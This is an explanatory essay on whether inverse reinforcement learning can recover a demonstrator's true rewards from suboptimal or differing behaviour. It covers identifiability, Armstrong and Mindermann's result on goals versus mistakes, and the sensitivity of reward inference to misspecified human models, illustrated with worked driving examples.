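# Whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers the intentions of suboptimal or differing demonstrators, and what multi-modal reward models add

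## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a demonstrator wants from its behavior. The demonstrator can be a person, an animal or another program. The learner produces a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions to represent what the demonstrator wants. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their purchases. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a driver approaching a difficult merge on a freeway entry ramp. A learner could use stored trajectories of earlier merges to estimate how much a typical driver cares about speed and about safety.

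Inferring the intentions of real demonstrators is difficult because they make mistakes, hold false beliefs, and differ in skill and in what they want. Much of the difficulty comes from assumptions in the basic theory that seem harmless at first.

### The problem and its inverse

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s (where the car is, how heavy the traffic is) and the agent picks an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each next state s′, and the reward function gives a numerical reward, R(s, a, s′). A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The value of a state is the total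 discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and an optimal policy picks only actions with the highest Q.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem by inferring the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell sought the reward rather than a copy of the policy because they considered a reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a learner that knows a driver's goal can plan a new route on an unfamiliar road, where a copied policy would be of little use.

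For a finite set of states, with rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell could write down every reward function that fits. Call the demonstrator's action in each state a₁. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of every state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under a₁ and a. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, so the condition requires that a₁ lead on average to states at least as valuable as those a leads to. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from the definition of optimality.

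A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any behaviour, as do many less trivial rewards. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To choose among the rewards that pass, they preferred those under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and those that are small and mostly zero. These rules select a reward, but they don't ensure that it is the demonstrator's.

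### Three models of how people act on what they want

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) treat three such models as standard in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The oldest is optimality, which assumes that the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

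Boltzmann rationality allows for error. The demonstrator chooses with probability

P(a | s) = exp(b·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(b·Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The noise parameter b measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Near b = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as b grows the policy approaches the optimal one. Every action keeps some probability, but costly errors are rarer than cheap ones.

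The third model is maximum causal entropy. Here the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α·H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the Shannon entropy, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions, and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum has the same exponential shape as before, with 1/α in place of b and a "soft" version of Q:

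Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γα·log Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′)/α) ]

This kind of demonstrator uses the logarithm of the sum where an optimal planner would use the maximum over next actions, and the logarithm is always somewhat larger. Two options worth 0 each have a combined value of α·log 2, or about 0.69α. The demonstrator therefore prefers situations that leave several decent options, and may even favour an action that is strictly second best. Skalse and Abate think this makes some psychological sense. For example, a traveller may take the slower direct train because one missed connection would ruin the faster route.

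"Causal" means that each action depends only on past states, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. The algorithm guesses the weights, computes the policy they imply, compares that policy's average features with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

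### A driver who likes speed

Take a driver on an empty road who makes the same choice again and again, fast (+1) or slow (−1). The reward is w times the speed, so going fast pays w and going slow pays −w. There is no future to plan for, so the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models agree (with α = 1/b), and both give

P(fast) = exp(bw) / (exp(bw) + exp(−bw)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bw))

The driver goes fast with probability 0.982 both when w = 2 and b = 1 and when w = 1 and b = 2. The data determine only the product bw, so further observation cannot distinguish a keen but slightly careless driver from a less keen and more careful one.

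The optimality model does worse here. Because this driver sometimes goes slow, slow would have to be optimal too, and only w = 0 makes both choices optimal. The model therefore infers that the driver has no preference, even if the driver prefers speed and goes slow by mistake only a couple of times in a hundred.

### What unlimited data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much of the reward stays undetermined even when the learner has the right behavioural model and unlimited data.

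As in the driver example, a learner that assumes b = 1 when the truth is b = 2 will infer a w twice as large as the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that in the Boltzmann model, a wrong b affects only the scale of the inferred reward, multiplying the right reward by a positive constant. The same holds for α in the maximum causal entropy model. If the learner knows the noise parameter, the scale is not ambiguous.

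Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The driver gets an extra 9 for joining the motorway, loses 1 for every step spent on it, and loses 10 for leaving. These extras make the reward function look like that of someone who likes joining motorways, but they never affect a choice, because their discounted sum along any route depends only on the starting state. For example, joining and leaving one step later adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and staying longer before leaving also adds 0.

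Finally, a learner can redistribute reward over possible next states as long as the average stays the same, because only the average influences the driver. Suppose the driver with w = 2 approaches a traffic light that is equally likely to turn out green or red. A reward of 2 for going fast, whatever the light, produces the same behaviour as a reward of 10 on green and −6 on red, since both average 2.

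Most of this does no harm while the environment stays the same. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. So a learner with a correct Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model ends up with a reward that orders every policy as the demonstrator's own reward would. (An optimal demonstrator reveals less. The learner can work out which policies are best but, outside trivial cases, not how the others compare.)

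*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a construction that shows how little understanding this takes. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it, so the reward contains only the observed frequencies. For the driver with w = 2 and b = 1, the reward is −0.018 for fast and −4.018 for slow. The gap of 4 is the true gap, and in an unchanged environment this reward fits the behaviour perfectly and compares policies correctly.

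The harm appears when the environment changes, which matters because Ng and Russell wanted a reward function that would transfer. At a junction where the light is green one time in ten, the true reward for going fast is still 2. The redistributed reward now averages 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, worse than the −2 for going slow, so a car that optimises it will go slow. Shaping fails in the same way when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.8 the motorway bonus no longer cancels, and getting on and off the motorway earns 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1 each time.

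Skalse and Abate generalize such cases. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that any difference in the transition probabilities allows rewards that fit the old environment perfectly but are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new one. This is a worst case. A learner that prefers simple rewards would probably not infer the traffic-light one, and redistribution is impossible if the reward isn't allowed to depend on the next state. But both of these solutions rely on assumptions about the reward that don't come from the data. Different data can also help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that watching someone pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrows the possibilities.

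Scale also starts to matter once we weigh the driver's wishes against something else. If a passenger's dislike of speed has weight 1.5, the driver's preference outweighs it at w = 2 but not at w = 1, even though the driving is identical in both cases.

### Copying the driver and knowing what the driver wants

Whether this matters depends on what the learner is for. Imitation learning uses the inferred reward only as a means of reproducing skilled behaviour. Preference elicitation aims to find out what the person wants, so a reward that produces the right behaviour but misrepresents what they want is a failure.

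In one of the best-known results in the field, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner's policy produces the same expected features as the expert's, then both policies get the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

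Predicting the driver perfectly also does not guarantee the highest reward. A learner that copies the driver with w = 2 and b = 1, including the slips, predicts the driver perfectly but earns 1.93 per choice on average, while always going fast earns 2. The learner needs only the sign of w to choose to go fast every time. To determine how much speed the driver would give up for a quieter ride, it needs the size of w relative to other things the driver cares about, which the driving data do not supply.

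### Errors, skill and goals

The noise parameter b covers random errors, which become less likely the more reward they lose. Systematic errors instead recur in the same direction. A driver who wrongly believes that the left lane is faster will choose it every day, and a learner with a Boltzmann model will infer that the driver likes going slowly. Skalse and Abate mention better-documented cases: people seem to discount the future hyperbolically, which the standard models do not allow for, and they are often sensitive to risk, whereas the models assume indifference. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a mild mismatch between model and person can badly distort the inferred reward. A 2018 theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann limits how far a learner can infer both the errors and the reward from the same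 behaviour.

Demonstrators can also differ from one another in skill or in goals. Suppose two drivers share the goal w = 2, but one has skill b = 1 and the other b = 0.25. The first goes fast 98.2% of the time and the second 73.1%. A learner that assumes b = 1 for both will infer w = 0.5 for the second driver, mistaking lower skill for a weaker preference for speed. Now suppose the drivers are equally skilled but want opposite things, w = 2 and w = −2. If the learner pools equal amounts of their data, it will see fast driving half the time and infer w = 0, which describes a driver who does not care about speed, even though both drivers do.

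A multi-modal reward model is meant to avoid that last mistake. It holds several reward functions, or a whole distribution over them, instead of one pooled function. For these two drivers, the distribution would have one peak at 2 and another at −2. "Modal" refers to those peaks, the modes of the distribution. Skalse and colleagues instead use "multimodal" for a mixture of data sources, such as demonstrations and comparisons, and in other parts of machine learning it means text together with images. Lecture slides by Martin apply the word to behaviour, when people solve one problem in different ways, but two drivers who take different routes to the same office may well have the same reward function.

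Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability for every candidate reward function, may produce two peaks for a single driver because the evidence so far does not rule out either one. More data of the right kind on that driver can remove one of the peaks. But if the peaks represent two groups of people who want different things, both should remain however much data comes in.

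## Can behaviour alone separate goals from mistakes?

The optimality, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models each fix in advance how a reward function turns into behaviour. Nobody knows the right model for real people, so a learner has to infer from behaviour both what a person wants and how their choices fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour does not solve the problem.

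### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps reward functions to policies. The planner captures all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are examples of planners. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that reward and planner would act exactly as the person does.

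In the easiest case for the learner, it already knows the environment and the person's entire policy. It can predict every action, so watching for longer would add nothing. It still has to pick the right pair of reward function and decision process from all the pairs that fit the policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Since this planner produces π from any R, the behaviour rules out no reward function.

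Shaping and redistribution also leave the reward undetermined, but there a learner can make progress by watching the person in other environments. With an unknown planner that no longer works. We can treat every road the driver might ever use as part of one large environment, and the proof applies to it unchanged. Bayesian inference runs into the same problem. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is a sum over planners,

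P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p)

and it has no value until the learner decides how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

### Three explanations of a fast driver

A planner that ignores its reward may look like a trick, but other planners cause the same trouble. Take a driver who goes fast every time. All of these pairs fit perfectly:

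| Planner | Reward for fast | Reward for slow | What the driver wants | Loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: goes fast whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | To go fast | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | To go slow | 1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, and we can construct them for any behaviour. The greedy version gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so its reward function only copies the policy.

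The anti-greedy version comes from a more general construction. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that acts on a reward R as p would act on −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, (−p, −R) is too. This includes the true pair, so if the driver likes speed and is fairly good at achieving it, the same driving also fits someone who dislikes speed and is fairly good at acting against their own preferences.

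### What a wrong reward can cost

Suppose a car has to act for the driver without knowing which reward is right. Its regret under R, written Reg(π, R), is the reward it loses by following π instead of the best policy for R. Whatever policy π the car follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Under some reward function, the car's policy loses at least half the largest possible amount. Suppose, for example, that going fast is worth either +1 or −1, and going slow the reverse. A car that goes fast with probability q loses 2(1 − q) per choice on average if the driver likes speed, and 2q if the driver hates it. These losses add up to 2, the largest possible loss, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. The same reasoning works for any reward function R, because the losses, or regrets, under R and −R add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies.

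The bound comes from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. In the reviews NIPS published in 2018, one reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper advised them to put less emphasis on the bound and more on their result about simplicity, which was new.

A learner can still copy the driver without knowing the true pair. Not knowing it becomes a problem when we want the car to drive better than the driver, because the learner then has to identify which of the driver's actions were mistakes.

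*The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find only a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, yet Christiano considers even this "easy" problem wide open. Researchers usually improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would only reproduce what the person does, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the learner needs a model of the person's errors so that it knows what to leave out, and greater accuracy doesn't show which error model is right.

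Christiano allows an exception for narrow domains where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly correct. Such a model may be enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

If accuracy cannot separate the pairs, the obvious next criterion is simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving it with each extra bit.

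A program that outputs the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward needs only a few more lines to output a degenerate pair instead. Those lines apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, then either wrap the policy in an indifferent planner with zero reward or turn it into a reward function for a greedy planner. If they take up c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong remarked in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has ever made was the best available.

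Reversing both halves of a pair takes little more than two minus signs, so the true pair and its opposite are also within c bits of each other. If c were 10, the prior could favour one over the other by at most 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, and the proof does not establish which one. More data would not shift the odds, because both pairs predict the same actions.

When two theories always make the same predictions, physicists can use either one, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. But a car acting for the driver has to choose between the two rewards, even though they fit the driver's behaviour equally well, because they lead to opposite actions.

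These theorems hold only for a programming language in which the extra lines are short. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Switching languages changes a pair's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language "reasonable" is an open question. Still, designing a language to favour the true pair would not help much, since the designer would have to know that pair already.

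Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well might penalise the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for each available action, but not the indifferent pair, which runs it only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because every degenerate pair has one trivially simple half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a learner could still combine them, using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

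The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but the proof doesn't rule out that the true pair is *at* the minimum. People may in fact pursue goals with an imperfect planner, and describing the goals and the planner may be the shortest way to describe what they do. If so, a learner that always picked the shortest program might well find the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, is far more complex than the minimum. Part of their evidence is how intricate human biases are. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a reasonable pair would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the intricacy of biases can't establish the conjecture alone,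 because the person's policy already contains every such detail.

Disagreement about which choices are mistakes is better evidence. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If two people can agree on every fact about a choice and still disagree about whether it is a mistake, then that classification adds information the behaviour does not contain, and the reasonable pair would take extra bits to describe. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it. The NIPS reviewer who praised the simplicity result at first found the corresponding assumption in the submitted version unjustified, but accepted the explanation in the authors' reply. Another reviewer objected that the paper had no data on people.

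### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these "normative assumptions" from observation. One such assumption, that the driver usually does better than chance, rules out the anti-greedy pair. The Boltzmann model is a much stronger assumption, but a learner that uses it misinterprets systematic errors. They hope that some weaker assumption, combined with enough data, will suffice, and algorithms that learn people's biases depend on finding such an assumption.

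People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem, which applies to people too, because people who agree must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. People also disagree, and in 1984 Miller found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviours.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, finds that a learner trying to borrow these shared assumptions by modelling how people interpret one another would face the same difficulty. It would have to separate the part of the brain that interprets other people from everything else the brain does, and it may have no principled way to do so without already understanding what a preference is.

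Asking the driver doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and a planner produces the driver's words as well as the driver's speed. "I like going fast" may be a sincere report or an attempt to impress a passenger. Armstrong compares the problem to interpreting a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. A learner could predict every sentence in a psychology textbook without treating any of them as information about which human choices are mistakes.

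Armstrong nevertheless describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough. The learner generalises from a handful of labels, such as one marking a case of anchoring as a bias, to a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then use the psychology textbook as evidence. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a matter of taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The learner would then miscategorise behaviour wherever it had no labels, and making it more intelligent would not help. Neither theorem settles which scenario is closer to the truth, and that is partly an empirical question.

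Replying to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to be more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences, so the differences could expose some biases. The comparison gives the learner a second source of evidence with different errors, but it also relies on a new normative assumption that the same preferences underlie people's actions and their approval.

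Another option is to examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know what the algorithm's variables mean, and in a human brain they are unlabelled.

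### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Alice's call fits two opposite goals because it also fits two different beliefs about Bob's hand. Economists face a similar problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) use a counting argument to show how badly underdetermined the problem is when preferences and beliefs must be inferred together.

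With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1. The unknowns number

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

The 1 is the discount factor. The middle term counts the rewards, with one reward per state taken as known, and the last term counts the person's beliefs about how likely each next state is after each action. With 10 states and 2 actions, the learner observes 10 numbers and has to infer 211. (Believed probabilities must also add up to 1, which removes 20 of the unknowns, but 191 is still far too many.)

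A driver choosing between two lanes shows what can go wrong. Let d be how much faster the driver believes the left lane to be, and w how much the driver likes speed. With b = 1, the Boltzmann model gives

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wd))

so the data determine only the product wd. The driver goes left 73.1% of the time if w = 2 and d = 0.5, but also if w = −1 and d = −1. One driver likes speed and thinks the left lane is faster, and the other dislikes speed and thinks it is slower. An unknown noise parameter could only change the size of w, but an unknown belief can reverse its sign.

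Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. If the left lane is in fact slower by 1, a learner that makes this assumption will infer w = −1 and conclude that the speed-loving driver dislikes speed. Another common assumption is that the learner knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Watching the person in a second environment does not remove the problem, because the learner still needs to know what the person believes about each environment.

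Sometimes it makes more sense to assume the goal and infer the beliefs. In 2025, Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win and estimated how the players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but few everyday activities have such an obvious goal.

### Testing a biased user

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who misperceive the outcomes of their choices. A user chooses repeatedly among several options, and option k succeeds with probability μₖ. The user keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw, a method known as Thompson sampling. An observer, such as an AI assistant, sees the choices but not the outcomes.

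Suppose the user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. To this user, option k seems to succeed at the rate

νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ)

An unbiased user whose options really do succeed at these rates would be just as likely as the biased user to register a success at every step, would update in the same way, and would make each choice with the same probability. The two users would therefore produce exactly the same distribution of choices, however long the observer watched.

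With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70%. The biased user will come to favour the worse option, and an assistant that treats choices as preferences will go on recommending it. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with these values of u and v, among others, and trained classifiers to distinguish the biased users from their unbiased counterparts. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

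This result is weaker than Armstrong and Mindermann's in one respect. Biechy and colleagues assume that both users want successes and use Thompson sampling, so an observer who also sees the real outcomes can tell the two users apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has complete information about the environment but still fails, because it has no such assumption about the planner.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene, this time considering confirmation bias, in which a user who expects an option to succeed tends to register its failures as successes. Such a user can keep choosing a bad option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds. If the observer makes the option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident biased user carries on. Biechy and colleagues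 prove that a finite run of forced failures can make the observer's error rate as small as desired. In their simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two kinds of user by 90%, while the theoretical guarantee required 260.

The test does not work for every bias. If a user sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), forced failures look the same to that user as to an unbiased one, so the observer learns nothing. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening remains open. Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users rather than people, and they acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away. They also think real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

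Even a successful test depends on the observer considering the right explanations. Someone may keep choosing a failing option out of loyalty, as fans do with a losing team, and the test would classify that person as biased. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies here, because a person's responses to forced failures are part of the policy, and the theorem assumes that the learner already has the whole policy.

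## How much does a slightly wrong model of the person matter?

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake impatience for a lack of interest in a reward. Suppose someone takes 1 unit of reward now instead of a prize that would arrive two steps later. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the prize's value by 0.9² = 0.81 and infers that the prize is worth less than 1.24 to them. If their discount factor is really 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5² = 0.25, so the prize may be worth up to 4.

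Since a learner cannot separate goals from mistakes by behaviour alone, it has to assume something about how people choose, and the assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that even estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. But 0.5 is a long way from 0.9, and if the person's discount factor were 0.89, the limit on the prize would rise by only 0.03. If small errors in the model always had such small effects, researchers could refine their models gradually and expect the inferred rewards to improve too. Two groups have studied whether this is so and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

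### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are the more optimistic group, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the unknown reward with a list of parameters θ, and the learner picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each action is under the person's policy than under the model, and averages it over the person's actions. It is 0 when the two agree, and 0.60 when a driver goes fast 98.2% of the time but the model predicts 50%.

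The first result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any behavioural model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible demonstrator who is as close to the model as we like, but whose reward parameters the learner gets wrong by at least half the range of possible values.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The person follows the Boltzmann model exactly, except when θ is below 0.001. Then the probability density in a tiny interval around one particular number, say 1, is a billion times higher than the model predicts. When the learner sees the person pick 1, it infers that θ is near 1, although θ is near 0. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, this person picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost perfect on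 average. The learner fails only because its data consist of those rare choices, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

Their second result excludes such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters vary. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π\* ‖ π̃) ]

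where θ\* and θ̃ are the true and inferred parameters, π\* is the person's policy, and π̃ is the model's prediction for someone with the true reward. The left side is an average over datasets, the right side over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner selects θ̃ over θ\* because its model fits the person's actions better with θ̃. No model can fit those actions better on average than the person's own policy does, so the improvement in fit is at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity means moving a distance d from the best-fitting parameters worsens the fit by at least (c/2)d², so (c/2)d² is also at most the divergence.

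This bound is weaker than it looks. It limits the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the limit on the error only to a tenth. The bound is also looser when c is small. For the driver who chooses between fast and slow with b = 1, c is at most 0.07 if w = 2 is among the possible values, because a driver with w = 2 almost always goes fast and so reveals little about how much they like speed. This allows a squared error of 28 times the divergence.

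Log-concavity seems natural in many cases. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a counterexample on a nine-square grid, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

For a wrong discount factor, they also show that the divergence is at most

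2|A|·Rmax·|γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions, Rmax is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ\* are the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to 3.6, six times the divergence between the fast driver and a coin toss. So the theorem guarantees that the error vanishes as the model becomes exact, but it doesn't guarantee that a mistake of 0.01 is harmless.

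### Tests on grids and in a landing game

Errors with simulated demonstrators were smaller than this bound would suggest. Hong and colleagues built three grids of 8 by 4 squares, each with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava that traps anyone who enters it. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner was given all of this except the goal's value, which it searched for between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated how often moves go wrong and headed for the distant goal too readily. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the waypoint, which made the goal look less valuable than it was. In all three grids, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value.

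The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how simulated pilots flew. Some pilots misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others had only partly learned to fly because the researchers stopped their training early.

Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten, then gave the learner a series of behavioural models that blended this policy with near-optimal play. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

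This is encouraging, but it is an easy test. In every experiment, the learner had to find only one number. Each model also included more of the correct answer than the last, whereas a researcher who adds one bias at a time has no guarantee of getting closer. Combining ten people into one policy averages out their individual mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well the learner would do with any one of them.

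### When the reward can be anything

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a learner can guarantee when the reward may be any function of the state, the action and the next state. They assume the learner sees the person's whole policy. Let f be the learner's model of how rewards produce behaviour, and g the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. If the true reward is R\*, the learner sees the policy g(R\*) and returns some reward R that explains it, so that f(R) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to g if every such R is close enough to R\*. The definition also requires that the learner would recover a close enough reward if f were correct, and that f can explain every policy g might produce.

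In 2023 they counted a reward as close enough only if it had exactly the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranked all policies in the same order. By either standard, the optimality model works only if it describes the person's behaviour exactly. A learner with the Boltzmann model finds the right best policies for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. This includes a driver who acts at random one time in ten, however bad the resulting mistake. But the learner would misjudge how this driver ranks the other actions. If the driver mounts the kerb as often as they dawdle, the learner will infer that they consider the two equally bad. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the noise parameter.

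An all-or-nothing standard treats a slightly wrong reward like a disastrous one, so the next step was to measure distances between rewards. Ordinary Euclidean distance is misleading here. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing the ranking of any policies, while a very small reward function is close to its exact opposite. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solved this by standardising the rewards first. Among all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the smallest, and rescale it to length 1. If s(R) is the result, the version of the distance that Skalse and Abate use is

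d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. By this formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

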